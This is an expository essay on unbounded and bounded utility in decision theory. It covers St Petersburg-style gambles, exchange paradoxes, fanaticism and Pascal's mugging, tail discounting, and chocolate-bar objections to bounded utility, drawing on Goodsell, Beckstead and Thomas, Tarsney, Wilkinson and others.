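Goodsell thinks we shouldn't assume, as most writers do, that expected utility is correct wherever it is finite. The finite sure-thing principle lets us separate one possible outcome from the rest of a gamble and add its contribution to the total, and we can repeat this any finite number of times. But adding infinitely many contributions requires something like the Countable Sure-Thing Principle, which a defender of unbounded utility has already rejected.

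Goodsell is right that expected utility theory needs a further axiom, but this is not a strong reason to doubt the theory, because a defender can still accept the Countable Sure-Thing Principle for gambles with finite expected utility. The defender could also object that a ranking with the bonus is plainly mistaken, since it lets prizes that add almost nothing to the linear gamble's expected utility raise the gamble's value above 3.

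### What symmetry adds

Goodsell goes on to consider three principles that would settle more cases:

- Shift: adding the same amount to every utility in two gambles doesn't change which is better.
- Scale: multiplying every utility in two gambles by the same positive number doesn't change which is better.
- Reflection: changing the sign of every utility in two gambles reverses which is better.

Goodsell explains that these principles don't follow from the arbitrariness of utility's zero point and unit. Changing the zero point or unit only gives the same outcomes new numbers, whereas the symmetry principles compare gambles on different outcomes. In one of his examples, the distances in value between death, a lump of coal, a cake and heaven are in the same proportions as those between bread, cake, pie and an earthly utopia. The shift and scale principles then require us to rank gambles on the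 first four outcomes in the same way as the corresponding gambles on the second four. Goodsell accepts this because he thinks only probabilities and relative distances in value should affect the ranking.

None of the three principles follows from his axioms, but he shows that all three are consistent with the axioms. Together they give exact values to some gambles that expected utility can't evaluate. For example, the symmetrical gamble is worth 0. If it were better than 0, changing the sign of every outcome would make it worse than 0, but because the gamble is symmetrical, this change leaves the probabilities of all its outcomes the same.

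The alternating gamble is worth exactly −1/2. To prove this, suppose it were better than −1/2. Then, by scale and reflection, multiplying its payoffs by −2 would produce a gamble worse than a sure 1. The alternating gamble is an even chance of −2 and this new gamble, because it pays −2 if the first toss is heads, and if it is tails, the remaining prizes are 4, −8, 16 and so on, which are −2 times the original prizes. But an even chance of −2 and something worse than 1 is worse than −1/2, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning shows that the gamble can't be worse than −1/2, so by completeness it must be exactly as good. Goodsell also agrees with Easwaran that the Pasadena game is worth ln 2, but reaches this value without relying on repeated plays.

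The shift principle also supports Colyvan's rule. Together with Goodsell's axioms, it implies that relative expectation correctly ranks two gambles whenever the difference between them has only finitely many possible values. Adding a continuity axiom extends this result to every pair of gambles with a finite relative expectation.

A slightly stronger scale principle would be inconsistent. It would make a gamble as good as a half chance of the same gamble with doubled payoffs, and nothing otherwise. For the St Petersburg gamble, the half chance of doubled payoffs gives prizes of 0, 4, 8, 16 and so on with the usual probabilities. That is the original gamble with its smallest prize reduced from 2 to 0, so it must be worse.

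### Two fair exchanges that guarantee a gain

In 2009 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane found a conflict between stochastic equivalence and a natural principle about exchanging gambles. Their example uses a St Petersburg gamble S and a separate fair coin. Gamble A pays 2 if the coin lands tails and twice the prize of S if it lands heads. Gamble B swaps these two payoffs.

| Prize of S | Separate coin | A | B | A + B | Two times S |
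|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Heads | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | Tails | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | Heads | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | Tails | 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | Heads | 16 | 2 | 18 | 16 |
| 8 | Tails | 2 | 16 | 18 | 16 |

A and B each pay 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, as S does. By stochastic equivalence, all three gambles are equally good. But A and B together always pay 2 more than twice the prize of S.

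The exchange principle holds that if two gambles are equally good, gaining one and giving up the other is as good as no change. Giving up S for A is then as good as no change, and so is giving up B for S. Since these two exchanges are equally good, the principle implies that gaining the first and giving up the second is also as good as no change. But this means gaining A and B and giving up two copies of S, which produces a certain gain of 2. By dominance, that is better than no change, which is a contradiction.

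We must therefore give up at least one of stochastic equivalence, the exchange principle, dominance and transitivity. Goodsell rules out giving up dominance or transitivity, so he compares the drawbacks of giving up stochastic equivalence with those of giving up the exchange principle.

Goodsell studies a stronger version of the exchange principle, on which adding the same third gamble to two others, state by state, never changes which of the two is better. In a very weak theory of choice, this version implies the finite sure-thing principle, the shift and reflection principles, scaling by any rational number, and Colyvan's rule for differences with finitely many possible values. It should also appeal to people who think that the value of the world is the sum of everyone's well-being, because it would let them compare the effects of two actions without knowing how much well-being exists in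 places that neither action affects.

Someone who keeps this principle but rejects stochastic equivalence must accept some strange rankings. A and B differ only in which side of the coin is favorable, so it's natural to think they are equally good. But then each must be better than S by exactly 1, although all three offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. Now suppose S is the second-toss gamble, which ignores a coin's first toss, and that this first toss is the separate coin. B is then the first-toss gamble, so a player should be willing to pay almost 1 to start counting one toss earlier.

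On this view, gambles can also be very hard to compare in practice. Goodsell imagines choosing between a St Petersburg gamble and an identical one that uses a spare coin for the first toss. If the player takes the original gamble, nobody tosses the spare coin, but she would need to know how it would have landed to subtract one gamble from the other. If the spare coin would have landed the same way as the original, the difference is zero and the gambles are equally good. If it would have landed independently, the difference has no expected utility. Under stochastic equivalence, she could ignore this obscure question, because the probabilities are the same either way.

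Goodsell also considers an observer who learns which of A and S a woman chose. Suppose that A is better and that she had no information about the coins when she chose. If good choices are also good news in ordinary cases like this one, the observer should be happier to learn that she chose A. But he learns nothing from this about how well things will turn out, because each outcome has the same probability whichever option she chose.

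Giving up stochastic equivalence is a smaller loss than it appears from these examples, because the principle rarely applies exactly. If one coin is even slightly more likely than another to land tails, the St Petersburg gamble on the first coin has an infinite advantage over the gamble on the second. Goodsell concedes that we can seldom know that two random processes have exactly the same probabilities.

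Rejecting the exchange principle creates a different problem. A woman who owns A and B could trade each of them for a copy of S, because each trade seems fair on its own. She would then be certain to end up 2 worse off. She can avoid this by considering both trades together, since dominance ranks A and B together above two copies of S. But then she can't evaluate a trade without considering everything else she owns, and she may not know what trades she will be offered next. This problem never comes up with finite expected utilities, because the expected utility of a collection of gambles is the sum of their expected utilities.

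Goodsell prefers rejecting the stronger exchange principle to rejecting stochastic equivalence, and he has a good argument that this gives up less. In his weak theory of choice, the finite sure-thing principle and Colyvan's rule for differences with finitely many values together rank every pair of gambles that the exchange principle ranks. Someone who rejects the exchange principle can therefore keep all these rankings, though she must explain in some other way why they are correct. Someone who rejects stochastic equivalence has to change how she ranks particular gambles.

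Meacham also keeps stochastic equivalence, which he calls a "Moorean fact", meaning something more certain than any argument against it. He replaces the exchange principle with a weaker one, on which one gamble is not worse than another exactly when gaining the first and giving up the second is not worse than no change. One could instead keep the exchange principle and require only that gambles with the same probabilities are never better or worse than each other. Either combination is consistent, but only if many pairs of gambles are unranked. Leaving pairs unranked doesn't prevent the loss. If A and B are each unranked against S, the woman may still trade both for copies of S without accepting something worse, and lose 2 for certain.

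The conflict can't arise for someone whose utility is bounded, because no gamble could then have the properties required of S. A gives an even chance of 2 or twice the prize of S. If the expected utility of S is finite, as it must be when utility is bounded, the expected utility of A is 1 greater, so A and S can't give the same prizes with the same probabilities.

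## Tiny probabilities of enormous gains

Lin's trip and the guaranteed gain from swapping tickets both involve gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Another objection to unbounded utility uses a gamble with only two. If utility has no upper limit, then for any utility u and any probability p, however small, some prize has a utility greater than u/p. A chance p of that prize, with utility 0 otherwise, is therefore better than getting u for certain.

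In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) use "recklessness" to mean being willing to give up a sure good, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite gain. Others call it fanaticism. Someone who ranks gambles by expected utility is reckless exactly when their utility has no upper bound, because a bound limits how much a small chance can be worth.

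In 1977 the economist Robert Aumann argued that utility is bounded, because unbounded utility would justify reckless gambles. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) quotes his example, in which Paul can look forward to a long, happy and useful life. If Paul's utility is unbounded, he would trade that life for a 1 in 10^100 chance of some sufficiently good prize, with death otherwise. Aumann found this "about as hard to swallow as the idea of infinite utility". If Paul values every happy year equally and expects 50 more, he would take the gamble for any prize of more than 5 × 10^101 happy years.

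### Pascal's mugging

Hanson's leverage penalty is meant to solve Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky posed in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned into a dialogue in 2009. In the dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous but finite reward in return. In Pascal's wager, by contrast, the reward for believing in God is infinite.

Suppose that Pascal values his wallet as much as one happy day, and thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his word. If Pascal values every happy day equally, he should hand over the wallet for a promise of two quadrillion happy days. If he thinks the chance is smaller, the mugger can make up for it by promising more days.

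A prior that penalizes large stakes would give Pascal a reason to keep his wallet, but it doesn't answer Aumann, who stipulates the chance of winning. Someone with this prior could refuse every mugger and still accept reckless gambles when the odds are given.

Similar reasoning arises in decisions about charity that involve no suspicious stranger. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) discusses Bostrom's estimate that a future civilization could support 10^52 lives. If the estimate has even a 1 percent chance of being right, reducing the risk of human extinction by 1 in 10^30 would save 10^20 lives in expectation. Tarsney doesn't think it irrational to choose such a long shot over a likely and substantial benefit to people alive now, but he finds it hard to believe that rationality requires it.

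### Fifty thousand swaps

Recklessness is hard to reject because it follows from a series of choices that each seem sensible. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her 10 years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

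| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10^22 |

The example resembles van der Rijt's story of the Devil and the rich man, but the series ends. We can therefore compare the last ticket with the first and needn't ask what happens to someone who never stops. There are three possible responses:

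- Recklessness: the last ticket is better than a certain year of life, although its holder is almost sure to die at once.
- Timidity: at some point another swap is not an improvement, no matter how many years the devil adds, because of the slight extra risk.
- Non-transitivity: each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

If a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight reduction in its probability, we can go from a sure good to a prize with any probability above zero in finitely many steps, each of which is an improvement. By transitivity, the final long shot is better than the sure good. The argument works for any sure good and any standard of what counts as a slight reduction.

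Bounded utility leads to timidity, as it does for van der Rijt's rich man. With the same utility function, x/(x + 100) for x years, the dying woman accepts the first five swaps, which bring her to 100,000 years with a utility of about 0.999001. The sixth would multiply her chance by 0.999, so even a prize with a utility of 1, the upper bound, would be worth only 0.999 by comparison. She would therefore refuse however many years the devil offered. If each swap reduced her chance by only one part in a million, she would stop at 100 million years.

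If her utility has diminishing returns but no bound, the devil only has to increase the prize faster. If her utility were the base-10 logarithm of x + 1, she would accept 999 of the original swaps and then stop, with a 37 percent chance of living for 10^999 years. But he could persuade her to continue by doubling the number of zeros in the prize each time, which roughly doubles its utility.

Beckstead and Thomas don't examine non-transitivity in detail, but non-transitive preferences would do little to help the woman if the devil offered his swaps one at a time. She would still prefer each new ticket to the one she held, so she would end up with the last one.

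Timidity may seem acceptable when someone is deciding about her own lifespan, but Francis argues in *Summary*, a short account of the paradox, that it is much harder to accept when the prizes are other people's lives. Each swap then multiplies the expected number of lives saved by 9.99, and refusing one means letting vastly more people die to avoid reducing the chance of success by 0.1 percent.

### Recklessness without expected utility

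Giving up expected utility theory instead of bounding utility does not necessarily avoid recklessness. The best-known alternative, the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, lets a cautious person give less weight to the better outcomes of a gamble. For a gamble with one prize, the prize's utility is multiplied by a function of its probability, such as the square, so a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion. But if utility is unbounded, some prize is worth more than a trillion times as much as the sure good, and the theory still recommends gambling on that prize.

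Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory also has a version of the St Petersburg problem. Their argument uses only transitivity and dominance.

1. Choose any prize x. Recklessness guarantees a second prize such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x for certain, a third such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on.
2. Combine them in a gamble with a 1/2 chance of the second prize, a 1/4 chance of the third, a 1/8 chance of the fourth, and so on.
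3. This gamble is at least as good as the 1/4 chance of the third prize alone, which is better than the second prize for certain. The same reasoning applies to every other prize, so the gamble is better than anything it could yield.

Someone who squares probabilities could be offered a gamble whose prizes have utilities beginning 1, 8, 256 and 32,768. She would value a 1/2 chance of 8 at 2, a 1/4 chance of 256 at 16, and a 1/8 chance of 32,768 at 512. Each value is higher than the utility of the previous prize, so even though she rejects expected utility theory, she would trade any result of the gamble for a new ticket, as Lin would.

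If infinite goods are possible, a reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to a sure finite good. At any such chance, a large enough finite prize would already be better than the sure good, and an infinite prize is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization that can either build a utopia or look for a way to produce infinite value, though its people are nearly certain that no such way exists. If they are reckless, they will probably keep searching after each failure unless they become completely certain that producing infinite value is impossible.

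Giving reckless theories some credence may be enough to make someone reckless. Suppose a woman is unsure which theory of value is correct, but she and every candidate theory rank gambles by expected utility. If she also prefers an option whenever at least one theory ranks it higher and none ranks it lower, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, with positive weights. For example, she might give x/(x + 100) a weight of 0.999 and x a weight of 0.001. The sum has no upper limit, so she is reckless even though she thinks the bounded theory is almost certainly right. Beckstead and Thomas note that she could avoid this by following only the theory she thinks most likely. They present the result as a problem for applying expected utility to uncertainty about values, not as a proof that everyone should be reckless.

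### Whether to trust the intuition

Wilkinson (2020) is the strongest defender of recklessness. In the main example of *In Defense of Fanaticism*, a donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria or to research that has a tiny chance of allowing life to continue forever. He argues that the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100, and that this is still true if the number of future lives is finite but large enough.

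Wilkinson admits his own intuition is against this, but he thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as with a one-in-a-million chance. In others, many people thought an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and some subjects would not pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. The people in these studies all seem to have treated small probabilities as zero, which is clearly a mistake when the probability is 1 percent. Beckstead and Thomas add that people also judge large numbers poorly, and may not be able to ignore the suspicion that someone who offers an astronomical prize is lying.

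These findings weaken the case against recklessness, but they don't explain all of it. The jurors overlooked a difference between probabilities, whereas Aumann's readers know exactly how improbable Paul's prize is, and the gamble looks worse when they think about how small 1 in 10^100 is. Our trouble with large numbers is more relevant, since we can't picture 10^101 happy years. That could explain why we undervalue the prize, but it doesn't show whether the prize's value has a limit.

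Wilkinson therefore also relies on general principles. One is scale independence, a version of Goodsell's scale principle for amounts of value, such as numbers of lives. Suppose that no prize, at some tiny probability, is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. There are then two possibilities:

- For some smaller number of lives, say 10, a large enough prize at that probability is better than saving them for certain. Multiplying both options by 100 reverses the ranking, which violates scale independence.
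- No prize at that probability is better than saving even a minute fraction of a life for certain. Somewhere between that probability and 1, there must then be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than any prize at the higher one, however small.

Bounded utility violates scale independence. With the function x/(x + 100), a half chance of 1,000 is better than a certain 50, because its expected utility is about 0.45 rather than 0.33. Multiplying both amounts by 20 reverses the preference, because a half chance of 20,000 has an expected utility of only about 0.50, compared with 0.91 for a certain 1,000.

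Wilkinson defends scale independence partly by pointing out that value has no natural unit, so the numbers in the scaled gambles could also describe the originals. But neither scale independence nor Goodsell's principle follows from this, because a thousand lives and 50 lives are different outcomes whatever unit we use. Scale independence has some appeal for people who think each life adds the same value, but someone who already believes in a bound can consistently reject it.

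### Ignoring small probabilities

The main alternative to a bound is to treat small enough probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have revived the idea. It allows Paul to refuse to give up his life, and Pascal his wallet, without limiting how good an outcome can be.

Smith argues that decision-makers have limited time and can't calculate probabilities exactly, so any rule for them must allow a margin of error. Since they may ignore outcomes with probability zero, they may also ignore outcomes whose probability is close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that a rule allowing this would need a margin of error too, so decision-makers could ignore probabilities up to twice the original margin, then three times, and eventually any probability at all. He also notes that on the version Smith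 seems to prefer, the threshold for ignoring an outcome is always below the smallest probability in a gamble with finitely many outcomes. That version deals with the St Petersburg gamble but not with recklessness.

Monton argues that maximizing expected value works well over a long enough series of gambles, but people live only once, and nobody lives long enough to benefit from a policy of taking one-in-a-trillion chances. Wilkinson finds this plausible for choices about one's own life but less so for morality, because how well the world goes depends on many people's choices. If they all take such chances, some might succeed.

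Under the simplest version of the rule, the value of an offer depends on how finely we divide outcomes. Suppose the devil offers a half chance of ten happy years. If "ten happy years" is one outcome, its probability is well above any reasonable threshold. But those years could go in countless different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If we count each way as a separate outcome, we must ignore them all, and the offer is worth nothing. The rule also excludes every outcome when the number of years is chosen at random from a continuous range, because each exact number has probability zero.

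Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting, which the philosopher Petra Kosonen also discusses in her 2022 dissertation. This method arranges a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and sets aside a fixed share of the probability at each end, such as the worst and best 1 percent. It compares gambles by the expected value of what remains, and uses the extremes only to break ties. Splitting an outcome into several equally good ones doesn't change the result.

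But tail discounting still has a sharp threshold. If we ignore the best outcomes up to a total probability of 1 in 100,000, a chance just below the threshold of saving 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of saving one life. Above the threshold, the method is as extreme as recklessness, because for any finite good we could have for certain, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize is better. A bound on utility avoids this abrupt change, since halving the probability of a prize always halves its contribution to expected utility.

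Ignoring small probabilities also causes trouble when choices are repeated. Suppose a man can save a minute by crossing a railway line instead of using a bridge. Each crossing carries a one in 2,000 risk of death, and he ignores risks below one in 1,000. He crosses every time, but after 10,000 crossings his chance of being alive is less than 1 percent. If he considered all the crossings as a single plan, the risk would be far above his threshold and he would use the bridge. His decision therefore depends on whether he considers the crossings one at a time or together. Someone who maximizes expected utility, bounded or not, never gives the risk zero weight.

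### Small changes in probability

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that most real decisions don't resemble Aumann's. A voter's candidate usually has a substantial chance of winning whether or not she votes, and her vote changes that chance very slightly. Someone who dislikes long shots would presumably also dislike giving up a sure benefit for such a tiny change. This suggests a more general rule that a large enough improvement in every possible outcome is always better than a small enough shift in probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however much better the good outcome is.

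Tarsney proves that this rule leads to circular preferences. Suppose a woman always accepts an extra year of life, whatever else happens, in exchange for a one-in-1,000 increase in the chance of a much shorter life. A draw from 1,000 numbered balls will determine how long she lives.

| Swaps accepted | Balls that give the shorter life | Shorter life | Longer life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 1,001 years |
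| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1,002 years |
| 2 | 2 | 2 years | 1,003 years |
| 999 | 999 | 999 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 years | none |

Each swap switches one more ball to the shorter life and adds a year to what every other ball gives. She accepts every swap and goes from 1,001 years for sure to 1,000 years for sure. Yet she must prefer 1,001 years to 1,000, so her preferences form a circle, and a smaller threshold would only make the circle longer.

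Bounded utility and tail discounting don't lead to such circles, so anyone who uses either must refuse one of the swaps. Tarsney concludes that neither fully captures the intuition against long shots. Tail discounting ignores a one-in-1,000 chance of a prize on its own but gives full weight to an increase in the chance of winning from 50 percent to 50.1 percent, because that change is in the middle of the distribution.

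A bounded utility function can also make eliminating a tiny risk matter more than a certain gain. Suppose someone has the utility function x/(x + 100), where x is the number of years she has left, and will live for a billion years unless an accident with a probability of one in a million kills her now. She can either eliminate this risk or gain ten years whether or not the accident happens. Eliminating the risk adds about 0.000001 to her expected utility. The ten years add less than a tenth of that, nearly all of it from the case in which the accident happens, because ten years on top of a billion are worth almost nothing to her. The longer she would otherwise live, the smaller the risk can be and still matter more to her than ten certain years.

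Tarsney suggests that people who dislike recklessness should leave some options unranked. The woman with the numbered balls could then accept each swap without preferring it, and treat her past choices as binding. After 999 swaps she would refuse the last one, because she knows it would leave her worse off than when she started. This only narrowly avoids a certain loss, since she now has a 99.9 percent chance of living 999 years instead of a guaranteed 1,001. Tarsney says that taking the policy this far may be unreasonable, though not obviously irrational.

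### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

*Exceeding Expectations* offers a different middle way. Tarsney proposes that rationality requires only that people obey stochastic dominance, which is also one of Goodsell's axioms. This requirement seems far too weak. A one-in-1,000 chance of gaining 2,000 doesn't dominate a certain gain of 1, because it is much less likely to yield a gain of at least 1. But Tarsney shows that the gamble can come to dominate when people are uncertain about the background, meaning value in the world that their choice doesn't affect.

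Suppose the chooser cares about the total value in the world and doesn't know how much already exists. She considers one amount most likely, and the probability density halves with every 2,000 units above or below it. For a given total below that amount, let t be the chance that the existing value alone is less than that total.

- A certain gain of 1 makes up the shortfall only if it is no more than 1, which has a probability of about 0.00035t.
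- The prize of 2,000 makes up any shortfall of up to 2,000, which has a probability of 0.5t. Since she wins it only one time in 1,000, the gamble makes up the shortfall with a probability of 0.0005t.

The gamble is therefore more likely than the sure gain to reach this total, and a similar calculation gives the same result for every higher total. So the gamble stochastically dominates the sure gain, and she must choose it. But if the chance of winning were one in a billion, the probability of the gamble making up the shortfall could never exceed 0.000000001t, however large the prize. With this background, stochastic dominance never requires her to take a gamble with so small a chance of winning.

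This result is appealing because it requires people to take ordinary good bets but leaves extreme ones optional. However, the more uncertain someone is about how things will go without the gamble, the fewer long shots remain optional. Wilkinson reports that by Tarsney's estimate, which is based partly on our ignorance of how many planets are inhabited, many gambles with probabilities down to one in a billion are compulsory, and probably some with much lower probabilities. The argument has little force for someone like Paul, who cares only about his own life and has a fairly good idea of how it will go without the gamble. Stochastic dominance lets him refuse Aumann's offer, but it also lets him refuse many bets that most people would consider excellent.

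Wilkinson uses the same mathematics against people who reject recklessness. Suppose a woman uses tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst 1 percent of outcomes, and her uncertainty about background value concerns the ancient civilization of the Indus Valley. If she knew exactly how much value that civilization contained, she would prefer a certain gain of 1 to a one-in-1,000 chance of 2,000, whatever the amount was. While she is uncertain, however, the gamble stochastically dominates the sure gain, so she must prefer the gamble. She already knows that if years of archaeology revealed the amount, she would switch to the sure gain. Wilkinson calls this the Indology objection and thinks such preferences are deeply irrational.

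The principle behind this objection is close to the Countable Sure-Thing Principle, which defenders of recklessness can accept only for gambles with finite expected utility. Every gamble in the example has finite expected utility, so the objection to tail discounting is serious. Russell examines it in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), together with a related argument by Beckstead and Thomas about distant parts of space and time. Wilkinson defends an argument of this kind against objections from Russell and Goodsell in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

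People with bounded utility functions avoid the Indology objection because their preferences satisfy the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. If they would prefer the sure gain whatever they learned about the Indus Valley, they prefer it now. But their choice can depend on how much value that civilization contained, even though they can't affect it.

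## What a bound implies about lives saved and years lived

Someone with a bounded utility function can refuse Aumann's gamble without giving up expected utility theory. But she must accept that once there are enough happy lives or years, more of them add almost nothing to the value of a gamble. Several critics of bounded utility have tried to show how strange this is by weighing huge numbers of lives or years against a bar of chocolate.

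### Chocolate bars

McGee argued that if a person's utility has an upper limit, that person should give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today, provided the thousand years start late enough. Every happy millennium adds something to the person's utility, but the total can't exceed the bound, so the additions must shrink toward zero. Suppose utility is x/(x + 100), where x is the number of happy years. The first thousand years add 0.91, but the thousand years that begin in year 10 million add only about one billionth. A bar worth one happy minute adds about 19 billionths to a life that has no other happiness ahead.

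Russell and Isaacs point out that McGee assumes the bar adds the same utility whatever the rest of the person's life is like. If the bar instead counts as one more happy minute, she is choosing between 10 million happy years plus a minute and 10 million happy years plus a thousand more. Since her utility always rises with total happiness, she takes the thousand years. She also doesn't have to care less about the distant future, because a thousand happy years count the same whenever they come. Their value depends only on how many other happy years she has.

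That reply doesn't help with Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's Methuselah, who would give up a sure dollar for any chance, however small, of enough extra years. Someone with the utility function above, who values a dollar as much as one happy hour, would rather have the dollar than a chance of less than about one in 880,000 of any number of extra years. Her preference seems odd when only a dollar is at stake, but under expected utility theory, Methuselah's leads to recklessness. Anyone who shares it must also be willing to give up a long and happy life for any chance, however small, of a large enough number of extra years.

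Goodsell gives a version in which the chocolate and the lives never occur together. He credits the argument to McGee and says that the philosopher Caspar Hare presented it to him. A coin toss decides between a world with only one person, who is happy, and a world in which 100n people are born. We can choose one of two improvements:

- Chocolate: if the coin lands heads, the solitary person gets an extra chocolate bar. If it lands tails, n people live happy lives and the other 99n die painlessly as babies.
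- No chocolate: if the coin lands heads, the solitary person gets no bar. If it lands tails, all 100n people live happy lives.

If utility is bounded and n is large enough, n happy lives bring utility so close to its limit that another 99n add less than a chocolate bar does. Each improvement has a one-half chance of making a difference, so the chocolate bar is the better one. Goodsell finds this ridiculous, because it treats 99n lives as no more important than a chocolate bar.

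The reply to McGee doesn't work here because the bar goes to someone in a nearly empty world, so its value hasn't diminished. The argument assumes only that different possible outcomes contribute independently to a gamble's value, which anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility accepts. A defender of bounded utility therefore has to accept the verdict and can only dispute how large n must be.

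### How quickly lives stop counting

For a specific answer, let the utility of n happy lives be

u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/k), where k is 10 billion.

This function is almost proportional to n when n is much smaller than k, and it approaches 1 as n grows. Ten billion lives have a utility of 0.63, 30 billion have 0.95, and 100 billion have 0.99995. If a chocolate bar is worth a millionth of a happy life, it adds 10^−16 to utility in the nearly empty world. With 370 billion survivors, utility is only about 0.85 × 10^−16 below the bound, so the bar adds more utility than saving the other 37 trillion lives would.

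Large numbers of lives lose their importance much sooner in ordinary gambles. A 50% chance of saving any number of people has an expected utility below 1/2, so it is worse than saving 6.94 billion people for certain. Yet the function permits some long shots that people who dislike recklessness would want to avoid. A one-in-a-million chance of saving an unlimited number is worth about as much as saving 10,000 people for certain. Someone with this function would let 9,999 people die for a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion.

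Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to show how a bound can make a small loss outweigh an enormous gain that is far more likely. A ticket has a 10 percent chance of winning, and the prize is that 1,000 lives are saved. We can multiply the prize by 10 if we accept a 1 percent chance that the rescue partly fails and saves only 999. We can keep multiplying the main prize by 10, but each time a failed rescue saves one person fewer, until after 1,000 steps it saves nobody.

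Someone with the function above stops after nine steps, when the main prize is a trillion lives, even though every step looks like an improvement. The next step would save 9 trillion more people with a probability of 9.9 percent, and one person fewer with a probability of 0.1 percent. Saving the 9 trillion would add about 4 × 10^−45 to her expected utility, and saving one person fewer would subtract 10^−13.

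Goodsell also gives an example without any trivial goods. Most of us would rather take a 50% chance of saving a few people, say three, than save one of them for certain. Now suppose there are 10 billion groups of three. We can save one person from each group, or toss a single coin that saves everyone if it lands heads. With the same function, saving 10 billion people for certain has a utility of 0.63, and a 50% chance of saving 30 billion has an expected utility of only 0.475. So we should save one person from each group, although we would prefer the coin toss for any group on its own.

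This example is less damaging than the one with the chocolate bar, because its result depends on using one coin for everybody. If we tossed a separate coin for each group, about 15 billion people would almost certainly survive, with a utility of 0.78, so tossing the coins would be better than saving 10 billion for certain. It isn't obviously unreasonable to prefer 10 billion certain survivors to an even chance that nobody survives. But if we choose the person to save from each group at random, that preference conflicts with everyone's interests before the toss, because the single coin would raise each person's chance of surviving from one third to one half.

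### Lives that the choice can't affect

The calculations so far assume that no other lives matter. If utility depends on the total number of happy lives, including those in the past or in distant galaxies, it may already be close to the bound before we save anyone.

Under the exponential function, adding a fixed number of lives elsewhere does not change how options rank. The utility of n lives falls short of the bound by e^(−n/k), and another 10 billion lives elsewhere multiply this shortfall by 0.37 in every possible outcome. A linear function also preserves the ranking, because the extra lives raise every option's expected utility by the same amount.

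Only linear and exponential functions have this property, and neither kind is bounded when outcomes can be arbitrarily good or bad. If adding a fixed amount to every outcome never affects the ranking of gambles, it can only change the zero point and unit of utility. It must therefore multiply every difference in utility by the same factor. There are three possibilities:

- If the factor is 1, equal steps always add equal utility. The function is linear and has no limit in either direction.
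- If it is less than 1, each step up adds a fixed fraction of what the previous step added, so the total gain is finite. But each step down costs more than the last, so the losses have no limit.
- If it is greater than 1, the losses have a limit and the gains don't.

The function 1 − e^(−n/k) is of the middle kind. If we extend it to negative values, a loss equivalent to 100 billion happy lives has a utility of about −22,000, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of it outweighs the greatest possible gain. Russell gives a similar argument and also proves a theorem that assumes weaker principles in place of expected utility theory.

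A utility function bounded above and below must therefore sometimes reverse its ranking of two options as the background changes. One example is the choice between a sure gain of 1 and a 50% chance of gaining 3 under u(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which lies between −1 and 1.

| Value already in the world | Utility with the sure gain | Expected utility with the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.750 | −0.650 | Gamble |
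| 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 | Sure gain |
| 4 | 0.833 | 0.838 | Gamble |

The chooser can't affect the value in the left-hand column, but she has to know it before she can choose. This problem resembles the Egyptology objection, which Jeff McMahan raised in 1981 and Derek Parfit in 1984 against the view that a population is better the higher its average well-being. On that view, whether a couple should have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. The problem is milder for bounded utility. If utility is an increasing function of total well-being, another happy life is always an improvement, whatever happened in Egypt, and the background affects only which risks are worth taking.

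We usually don't know the background. The forum thread *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* is about people who can't tell how close they are to their bound. In principle, they can average over the possibilities. With the exponential function, they may not need to, because uncertainty about the number of lives elsewhere multiplies every option's expected shortfall by the same factor. This works only if that number is statistically independent of what the options will produce.

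Beckstead and Thomas construct a case in which the result of our choice depends on the same coin toss as the population of a distant galaxy. If the coin lands heads, the galaxy will contain 280 billion happy lives. Otherwise it will contain none. We can either create a trillion times that many lives here if the coin lands heads, or create 280 billion here if it lands tails and a further event occurs, which has a combined probability of one in two trillion. The first option offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability. But someone with the exponential utility function prefers the second, because if the coin lands heads, the distant lives alone bring her within 10^−12 of the bound. If the galaxy were certain to be empty, she would prefer the first.

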